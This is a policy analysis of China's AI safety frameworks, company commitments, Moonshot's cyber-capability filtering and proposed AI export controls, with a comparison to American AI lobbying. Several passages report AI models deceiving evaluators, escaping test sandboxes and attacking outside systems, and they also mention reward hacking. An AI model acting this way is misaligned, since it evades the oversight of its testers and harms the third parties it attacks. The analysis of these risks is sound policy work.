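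Together, these complaints make a stronger argument than any one of them alone. Beijing gives up almost nothing by issuing a nonbinding safety framework, and it gains goodwill abroad and something for the Foreign Ministry to cite when reporters ask whether China will slow down. No binding rule limits how capable a model a Chinese company may train, and Chinese labs are working on the self-improving AI that the framework warns about. If the government withdrew the framework, perhaps no Chinese training run would change.

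### What the government has said

The main text is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published every September since 2024. Each version has been more specific about loss of control than the one before. The table's account of the first two versions comes from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an article from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Its account of the third comes from Poe Zhao's interview in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The last column follows the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

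| Version | On losing control of AI | Main focus or addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Sep 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | Risks in the technology and in its uses |
| 2.0, Sep 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Indirect effects, such as those on jobs and ethics |
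| 3.0, Sep 2026 | Names recursive self-improvement, models that deceive evaluators and models that break out of test environments | AI agents and robots |

An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the new principle in version 2.0 was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The preface to TC260's version 3.0 asks whether the speed and direction of AI progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

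The remedies have been weaker than the warnings. Version 2.0 said open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but it only called on developers to do more to assess how security flaws spread from one model to another. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the technical measures on open models "unsatisfying" but considered the acknowledgment of the risk a significant step.

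Version 3.0 is more practical, with separate guidelines for research and development and an appendix on managing agents. According to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, the appendix advises organizations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and revoke the agent's credentials when it goes out of service. A bank using AI agents could follow that advice right away. But the advice would do little to slow a lab training a more capable model, and the lab could ignore the research guidelines without breaking any law.

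Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technical support center, which helped draft version 3.0, told China Central Television that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. It's hard to see why the center would volunteer this on state television if the document were pure publicity. But the lack of such testing also means the government can't yet check much of what it recommends.

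Other parts of the framework look more like diplomacy. OhmyNews points out that version 3.0 lists supply disruptions caused by some countries' export controls among the safety risks inherent in AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides. Both are complaints about Washington and have nothing to do with whether a model might deceive its testers.

The government has also begun to turn some warnings into duties, starting with AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to CNA, the policy directs developers to improve how they detect, interrupt and recover from improper behavior by agents. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say. TC260 published a practice guide on deploying agents securely in July,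 and in September it asked for comments on another about developing them. Zhao notes that neither is a mandatory standard.

China is preparing a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. If it is issued, it will be harder to dismiss than anything in TC260's framework, because companies will have to comply with it. It will constrain frontier labs more if it covers agents they use only in their own research.

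### What companies and researchers have promised

Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, was the only original Chinese signatory of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Other Chinese developers later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes both pledges and considers Chinese companies' safety work real, but says they discuss it little in public. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether companies like it are keeping their promises.

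State-backed testers may eventually make that easier. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, has a central role in corporate safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 CAICT updated its safety benchmark to cover deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its earlier benchmark had concentrated on content, adversarial attacks and applications. The benchmark doesn't require companies to act on a bad score, but a regulator would need a benchmark before it could set a limit.

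China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is CnAISDA, an association of existing organizations. Leading Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China was then investing heavily in AI development while starting to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks.

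CnAISDA's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, so readers of English see safety first and readers of Chinese see development first. This difference and the launch in Paris suggest that the founders had a foreign audience in mind. But both names contain both words, and anyone who reads Chinese can compare them.

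### What the labs are building

The best evidence for the view that the statements are cover comes from one week in September 2026. On Sunday the 13th, Z.ai said it would put about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round into its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system". The next day, TC260 released version 3.0 with its warning about self-improvement. On Thursday, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a road map for achieving self-improvement.

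CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the road map, *The Last AI Built by Humans*. In the first stage, an AI system carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. Later it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after release. In the fifth stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves AI. An improvement counts only if it outlasts the task and passes to later systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer doesn't qualify.

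The researchers expect automated AI research to shorten development, reduce labor and computing costs, and give companies a competitive advantage. They also say that genuine self-improvement requires strict safeguards, including verified testing environments where developers can check that an update is safe before deploying it. They give no timetable. They see software engineering as the easiest field and expect more obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery.

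This paper is a research agenda rather than a government program, and publishing an agenda is far from carrying it out. Z.ai's money is more concrete, though the company didn't say how it would divide roughly $3 billion between ordinary model development and self-training. Earlier in 2026, the developer MiniMax wrote that its 2.7 model could run reinforcement-learning experiments, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and use what it learned in its own training.

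Interest in self-improvement may be fairly new among Chinese developers. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast that predates the road map, Tse described the Chinese AI community as more concerned with practical applications than with self-improvement or AGI timelines. If Tse was right, Chinese labs moved toward self-improvement in the same years that official warnings about it became more explicit, so the warnings evidently didn't deter them.

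Researchers said in August 2026 that Kimi K3 had bypassed a test sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, according to CNA. Moonshot didn't respond when Reuters asked about it, and couldn't recall the model because its weights were public. The incident is good evidence that a leading Chinese lab's controls were inadequate, but poor evidence of insincerity, since a lab can take safety seriously and still fail at it.

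None of this conduct has literally contradicted the government's statements. Version 3.0 calls for vigilance about self-improvement, not a halt to work on it, and the road map similarly calls for safeguards. The September episode shows that a developer can follow the framework while pursuing self-improvement at full speed, which is the more defensible half of the argument that the safety statements are cover.

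### A model its developer made worse at hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the practice environments for its reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that Chinese safety talk is empty. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

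Moonshot built both versions, so the 9.5-point difference comes mostly from the filtering. The share of the test that the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot also made a sacrifice by filtering, since some customers want a model that can find vulnerabilities in their own software.

But a model that passes 81% of such a test is still a capable hacking tool. Moonshot's filtering slowed the growth of one dangerous skill, though K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

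Moonshot's explanation also sets a limit that depends on other companies' models. The company said it did not want to publish a model that pushed AI hacking ability beyond what already existed, according to The Indian Express. Whenever another company releases a better hacking model, Moonshot could release a more dangerous one of its own and still keep its word.

Other developers have taken steps that look similar, though less is public about them. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it. Work on autonomous AI at these three companies is also among the best support for the view that safety statements are cover for rapid development. According to Tsinghua CISS, a university research center,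 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, have both emphasized safety evaluation when discussing AGI in public.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory goes further than most by publishing its tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026, is its latest assessment of frontier risks in large language models. Lee explains that the laboratory sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and draws on what it calls the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety and capability should advance together. The name suggests a graph of safety against capability, on which a lab should stay near the diagonal.

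The same laboratory contributed authors to the self-improvement road map. Its safety work could therefore be read as cover, but it has published its risk assessments in enough detail for critics to use against Chinese models. Both activities match its stated philosophy of pursuing safety and development at once.

Concordia AI's independent tests of frontier models are less encouraging than the list of company measures. According to the title of its report for early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. An August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Moonshot's filtering is a safeguard against misuse. A developer can reduce misuse by removing data or refusing requests, and its customers and regulators will notice. Preventing loss of control, the subject of the framework's most dramatic passages, is a harder research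 problem with less immediate reward.

### Did regulation cause any of it?

The timing of Moonshot's decision suggests, but doesn't establish, that Beijing prompted it. About a week earlier, the Commerce Ministry had proposed banning exports of AI that generates malware. Colville, now an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, explains that the draft ban covers AI with high success rates at executing malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. A company that planned to publish a model's weights worldwide would have had good reason to avoid falling under the ban.

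However, the published draft can't explain the filtering, because a week is too short for Moonshot to remove the data, train the model and compare it with an unfiltered version. Moonshot may have learned about the rules early, since Chinese ministries often discuss rules with companies before publishing them. It could also have been responding to a warning on 1 September, when Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack outside systems.

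The decision may have had nothing to do with Chinese regulators. Kimi K3's problems in Britain had drawn attention in August, and CNAS wrote that month that Washington was weighing restrictions on Chinese models. The developer could have decided as it did because it wanted to keep its foreign customers. Its engineers may also have thought that publishing a highly capable hacking tool was a bad idea.

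No binding Chinese rule required the change. Companies must test a chatbot for 31 risks before filing it, but these are all kinds of content, and hacking ability isn't among them. A review committee could have asked for the change under the AI-specific ethics measures, but nobody has reported that one did. For the same reason, there is no good evidence that regulation caused DeepSeek's private testing or ByteDance's new department.

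Lee argues that Chinese developers usually worry most about violating rules on politically sensitive content, because a violation could endanger their business. If so, the state puts the most pressure on how models answer political questions, and companies' motives for working on frontier safety are largely their own. Moonshot's filtering is therefore evidence against the claim that Chinese labs don't care about safety, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the Chinese government restrains them.

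The simplest way to look for an effect of regulation would be to compare developers. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all filter cyber data from the models they publish after October 2026, and Chinese models that are never exported keep full hacking skills, the export rules are probably responsible. If only Moonshot filters this data, company policy is a better explanation.

### Deception, or two aims pursued openly?

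The most damaging deception would be to convince others that China is holding back its frontier labs, but Beijing hasn't claimed that it is. Lee points out that when Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, neither side agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way.

Chinese officials usually mention rapid development and safety together. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said in September that Beijing puts equal emphasis on the two, according to ETV Bharat. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking in Shanghai in July, urged people to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A January 2026 report by CAICT says that industry can achieve lasting growth only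 if it builds a "safety core" into the "development flywheel". The CAICT report thus presents safety as part of growth rather than as a reason to grow less.

Much of the warning is also aimed at Chinese readers, which would be odd if the purpose were to deceive foreigners. The Ministry of State Security told the public about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to a translation by Sinocism. It warned that people's own phones and computers might be the next targets. The American example was convenient, though, since the ministry could have mentioned Kimi K3 if it wanted citizens to worry about Chinese labs.

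Some of what looks like deception may be a translation problem. Lee explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can cover a runaway model, a cyberattack or a threat to the Party. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen worried that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more homegrown technology, but not slower development. An American who reads "AI safety" in an official translation may expect a policy on dangerous capabilities and find one on fake videos, even though no one in Beijing meant to mislead.

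Analysts of Chinese policy tend to describe Beijing's concern about AI safety as unsettled or selective. Matt Sheehan said on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that leaders hadn't made up their minds about it. He was describing the period before Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed governments in 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

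Schaefer's account explains the September week better than deception does. A government that thinks AI is dangerous in other people's hands, or when companies deploy it carelessly, would warn about self-improvement and still welcome Chinese research on it. Outsiders would struggle to tell that government from a cynical one, because both would publish the same documents and have the same labs.

The accusation that safety talk excuses rapid development is more plausible. Beijing can point foreign critics to its framework without giving anything up, whether or not its writers were sincere. Lee adds that China's frontier-risk community appears to have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. Sincere experts could therefore write a document that more powerful officials use as an excuse.

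### Do American labs pass the same test?

American labs also warn about AI while building it, so if that proves bad faith in China, it proves it in them too. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* collects some of their statements. One developer reported that AI had written more than 80% of the code added to its code base by May 2026 and was leading 26% of its internal research and development tasks by August. Another expects to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. One lab has warned that flaws in today's models could compound with each generation until humans lose control, and another admits that it doesn't know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

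These programs are more advanced than anything in the Chinese road map, and the warnings are blunter. American companies' safety policies are also largely self-imposed. Anthropic (2026) calls the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework. American models have escaped their tests too. National Law Review reports that more than 1,200 agents broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems, and that the developer noticed only after one of the targets began tracking the attack.

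In a September 2026 column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), Bloomberg writer Catherine Thorbecke observes that Silicon Valley's leaders keep describing doomsday scenarios but can't stop racing to build and sell AI. They often say China leaves them no choice, but Thorbecke thinks they have put the fiercest pressure on one another.

Most people who know these companies don't think all their safety researchers are frauds. A more ordinary explanation is that the labs believe both that AI is dangerous and that they should be the ones to build it. The same could be true in Shanghai and Beijing. A sincere developer and a cynical one might both warn about AI while building it, so we can't infer much from that behavior about how sincere either country is.

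An American lab that wants everyone to slow down can't force its competitors to, whereas the Chinese government could bind every lab in the country. Beijing's failure to turn its warnings about self-improvement into a rule is therefore more revealing than Anthropic's failure to stop alone. But the fairer comparison is with Washington, which hasn't limited frontier training either. The clearest difference between the companies is disclosure. American labs have published a good deal about how far AI has taken over their own research, which lets outsiders criticize them for it, while nobody outside DeepSeek knows what its internal tests have found.

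### What would confirm or refute it?

Nobody has produced direct proof of deception, such as an instruction telling labs to disregard the safety guidance that diplomats were promoting abroad. Without such proof, the most useful evidence will come from cases in which safety and speed conflict, because a government that says it wants both will eventually have to choose between them.

The mandatory agent standard is the nearest such case. The view that the safety statements are cover would be much harder to defend if the standard set pass marks for deception and sandbox escape, applied to agents that companies use only in-house, and delayed a product from ByteDance or Alibaba. That view would gain support if the final standard tested mostly for political content, or if drafting took years while new versions of the framework came out each September.

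Z.ai's self-training system is another test. If reviewers acting under the 2026 ethics measures forced Z.ai to add safeguards or wait, the state would have shown that it can restrain the kind of work its framework warns about. If no committee reviewed the project, the warning would look much less credible. Outsiders may not find out what happened, because China doesn't have to publish the reviews.

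Moonshot could provide evidence about itself much sooner. With its filtering so far, it has given up some hacking ability and, as far as anyone can tell, little else. It would give up far more by delaying a flagship model, withholding the model's weights after a bad test result, or keeping a fixed limit on hacking ability after American models had passed it.

Hart suggests watching who attends the AI dialogue the two governments have agreed to hold. "We want to see the technical experts showing up at the table," she told Axios. Their presence would be some evidence that Beijing is not attending only to gather information.

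A serious accident at a Chinese lab would be the most revealing test. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, so Beijing would have to decide quickly whether to use it. Schaefer thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could change how Beijing manages open-weight releases. But based on its handling of COVID-19, she expects Beijing would close itself off rather than share what happened.

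## What do the export controls proposed in October 2026 show?

Unlike China's chatbot rules, the export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 set thresholds for a model's size and the computing power used to train it. Officials justify the proposal partly as a way to keep AI under human control. It would also determine what foreign rivals can get from Chinese labs, so predictions about it follow from several of the competing interpretations of China's AI regulation.

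The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the proposal on 16 October as Announcement 48. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 40 technologies to add to the export catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The proposal would ban companies from exporting 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. AI accounts for six of the bans and 17 of the licence requirements, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

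Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes the listed technologies. The bans on AI exports cover systems that write and disguise malicious code, models trained on China's most sensitive data, powerful agents for settings such as defence, and accurate tools for checking cross-border data for deepfakes. The licence requirements cover the most advanced general models, AI that finds software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and technology for running more than 10,000 AI chips together.

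None of these bans and licence requirements is in force yet. The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not announced a final catalogue by 5 December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the controls as proposed. The Commerce Ministry issued a final export control on 30 November, but it covers legged robots and was made under different regulations, as ITHome's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制* (2026) shows.

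The registration duty has applied since the day of the announcement, even to exports already under way. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can require registration in other cases. The company must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

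The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax came within about a week. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls them approvals, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is different from getting a licence. MiniMax said it had registered some recent and upcoming models, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

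### Two models and three thresholds

A general model would need an export licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

The licence would cover the model's weights, source code, architecture, key checkpoints (copies saved during training) and methods for making training or use more efficient. The Straits Times says the parameter limit would apply to models trained on "important data", but both law firms treat the use of such data as a separate ground for control.

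Suppose a lab in Hangzhou has built two models, Crane and Finch. Crane has 2.5 trillion parameters but uses only 60 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text. This design, called mixture of experts, saves computing power. Finch is a small, cheap model that has 300 billion parameters and uses 20 billion per token. The lab trained Crane on 40 trillion tokens and Finch on 30 trillion.

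A common rule of thumb gives the computing power each model needed:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

| Threshold | Crane | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ training operations | 1.4 × 10²⁵, below | 3.6 × 10²⁴, below |
| 2 trillion parameters | 2.5 trillion, above | 0.3 trillion, below |
| Global top ten on any listed measure | 14th at best, no | 6th by usage, yes |
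| Licence needed? | Yes | Yes |

Crane needs a licence because of its size, even though its training used only about a seventh of the computing threshold. Finch needs one because it is popular. According to Akin, a model's rank counts at the time of export, so Finch might not need a licence if it slipped to 12th before the lab exported it. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and ranking sites often disagree.

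Real Chinese models are more like Crane than like a model that would reach 10²⁶ operations. In October, ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's estimates to put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. That number will probably grow quickly, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. A lab could design a model to stay just under 2 trillion, but a good one might make the top ten anyway.

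The 10²⁶ figure comes from American policy. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, and California uses it in SB 53, a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. The Chinese draft would apply it only when the technology leaves the country.

A model that passes none of these thresholds can still need a licence because of its training data. The lab would need one, whatever Finch's rank, if it trained Finch on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as data whose leak could endanger security, the economy or social stability. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that this applies even if the data stays in China. There are exceptions for data that is legally public and, with safeguards, for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data.

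### What stays open

The Commerce Ministry told reporters that most AI technology would remain free to export. According to Xinhua's account of the ministry's answers, the controls would depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreigners could therefore use Crane without receiving a copy of it. The table applies the ministry's answers to Crane.

| How Crane reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
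|---|---|
| An app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| A copy on the lab's own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Weights delivered to one foreign customer | Licence |
| First public release of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

As the last two rows show, the lab needs a licence for the upload that makes Crane's weights public, but once they are public, anyone may send them anywhere. Companies therefore have an incentive to publish large models before the final catalogue takes effect.

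How much the draft would hinder open-weight releases depends on what "automatic" means. The ministry says companies would be able to export almost as soon as they report. Colville points out that China has no procedure for automatic licences on technology. China has had one for imported goods since 2004, and those licences usually take ten working days. A similar wait would hardly matter to a lab that spends months on each flagship model.

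The category is also vague. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster. It isn't a model, but the draft covers technology that speeds up leading models, and DeepInfer supports a model that was then first on a popular usage ranking. Colville can't tell whether DeepInfer would need a licence, and DeepSeek's lawyers may not be able to either.

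Colville expects the ministry to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, but notes that it could later use the same system to delay or block them. In 2025 the ministry disrupted the world's supply of rare earths largely by processing ordinary export licences slowly. Officials can change how fast they process licences without a new law.

### Misuse, leverage or keeping technology at home?

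The official explanation is that terrorists, criminals or hostile states could misuse the technology. The proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code and the proposed licence for AI that finds vulnerabilities both address this directly. The draft would also ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous.

The proposed export controls may already have changed some products. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking skills. Alibaba also kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private. Because hacking skills weakened in all three companies' models, the proposal is a more plausible cause than it would be if only Moonshot's had changed.

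The companies also had time to prepare. Officials began working on the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies before publishing it, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. Two lawyers quoted there said officials had adjusted some technical limits since an earlier draft and accepted several of the companies' suggestions. This consultation makes it more likely that Moonshot knew of the ban before it filtered its training data.

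But the Chinese companies also faced other pressures in the same direction. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, and American developers were already restricting their own strongest hacking models. Ding and Anderson don't establish which pressure mattered most to the Chinese companies.

Preventing misuse explains much less of the other proposed controls. A method for making thinner solar wafers is unlikely to help anyone attack a power grid. A chip design could help a rival's industry or army, but it is not dangerous in the way that a malware generator is. The ranking test fits that aim especially badly, because a model could need a licence for being among the ten safest in the world. Such a rule makes much more sense as a way to protect valuable technology than as a way to stop dangerous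 technology from spreading.

A fellow of India's Takshashila Institution, writing in The Indian Express, describes the draft "more as a switch than a wall". In the columnist's view, Beijing wants to be able to cut off technology that others depend on, as Washington has done with chips. The columnist points out that foreigners who use a Chinese model online stay dependent on its provider unless they have the weights. The draft requires a licence for the weights but does not restrict online access.

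That asymmetry fits misuse prevention equally well, though, because a provider can watch for attacks and close an account but can't recall weights. Automatic licensing fits either explanation less well, since it makes public release one of the easiest routes even though it gives away the most control.

Other evidence for the leverage explanation is stronger. The Commerce Ministry promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would let it use licences to reward friendly governments. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 welcomed the draft because it would give China bargaining chips to match America's. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the move could be seen as a response to Western countries' own restrictions (*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security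 risks*, Boston 25 News).

China's leverage varies by industry. It is considerable in solar power, where Chinese companies lead the world. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) describes the addition of battery technologies to the catalogue in 2025 as a sign that Beijing was confident China led in them. The new draft also covers the design of AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced techniques, where China is behind. The United States would lose little without Chinese chip designs, so restricting them gives Beijing little leverage.

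The proposed controls would help keep Chinese technology at home, and this explanation fits the most clauses. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* quotes Chinese analysts who said one purpose was to prevent the outflow of core technologies. HK01 recalled that Chinese solar companies had exported production lines in the past and ended up with new competitors. The biomedicine clauses fit the same explanation, because a company could still license its gene-therapy platform abroad and collect the income but could not sell the platform to a foreign owner.

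The clause on foreign control is probably mainly a response to the sale of Manus, a Chinese start-up that built AI agents and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025. The Commerce Ministry examined the deal, and a security review led by the NDRC then forced the companies to undo it. Officials had to rely on their powers over investment. ChinaTalk explains that under the new catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence, even if the company had moved abroad first.

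The clause could cover a change in who controls a technology's owner, even if no code crosses a border. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the questions the ministries have left open, so a start-up with American investors can't be sure which investments the clause covers. Beijing has used the catalogue this way before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business.

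A few items fit none of the three explanations well. The draft would require licences for voice recognition and for translation between Chinese and minority languages above certain performance levels. ChinaTalk groups the language controls with those that protect state security, which is closer to the domestic-control reading.

*Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, mentions most of these aims. It describes the draft as "a clear signal" of China's resolve to safeguard national security and protect core technologies while staying open. The draft is a weak signal of restraint in AI development, because a government racing to build the most powerful AI would also want to keep its best technology from rivals.

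### A limit at the border

The proposal does not limit the size of the models Chinese labs can train in China. The Hangzhou lab could build a successor to Crane with ten times the computing power and keep it for its own researchers without applying for an export licence. Under the export catalogue, it could also develop a system that writes malicious code, provided the system stayed in the country. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. If so, the export ban may keep the strongest tools available to Chinese agencies while denying them to everyone else.

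The draft could still affect research at labs that train on foreign servers. To train on them, as Moonshot does with rented chips, a lab has to send its code, architecture and sometimes checkpoints abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that moving restricted technology to servers abroad can count as an export even when the same company keeps full control of it.

The promised automatic licences would cover computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, as well as joint research using foreign resources. Renting from a foreign owner doesn't clearly fall under either. Alibaba, which runs its own data centres overseas, might therefore get an automatic licence while Moonshot has to wait for an ordinary one.

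A lab might have to wait for a licence before it could start training a 2-trillion-parameter model, because it chooses the number of parameters in advance. It would reach 10²⁶ operations only late in the training run. American limits already threaten Chinese labs' access to overseas computing. If Chinese officials were also slow to license its use, the draft would delay frontier training at some labs, even though it was meant to keep their code in China.

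## How is China used in American arguments about AI regulation?

Before China had any binding AI rules, American technology companies were already warning that American regulation would help China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified in the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data on millions of users. As lawmakers considered privacy rules, Zuckerberg said American companies still had to be able to innovate in areas like facial recognition, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors," according to Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete*.

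Companies soon used the argument against other measures. In 2021 a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Apple warned that House antitrust bills would undermine American leadership in technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, applied the argument to AI rules in general, telling an interviewer, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." At about that time, Beijing was cracking down on technology companies.

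Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 used the same rivalry to argue for a bigger role for government, including more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research groups involved in that policy. Of these episodes, the chip controls are the clearest case of fear of China changing American AI policy, but they added regulation, and American chip companies lost sales because of them.

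It is much harder to show that the argument has stopped a rule. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the warning about China may not have been the reason.

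On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." R1 can't have caused a decision that Trump had already made. China did have AI rules by then, including tests that chatbots had to pass before launch.

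Transformer found that OpenAI's 2025 submission on the administration's planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. The proposals included faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. In the finished plan, the administration promised to remove regulatory barriers and speed up construction. But Trump's officials already favored deregulation, so the overlap is poor evidence that OpenAI persuaded them.

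The argument has also failed outright. Technology companies want Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws, and the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead." But in the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against barring states from regulating AI (Dorsey, 2025, *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*). The vote is a large exception to what Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described to Transformer as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Lobbyists kept trying, and a political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

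### The executive order of June 2026

In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how good new models were at hacking. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order. Most of it directed agencies to strengthen their own networks. One section invited developers to give the government early access to their most dangerous models for up to 90 days. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly barred using the section to create a licensing system.

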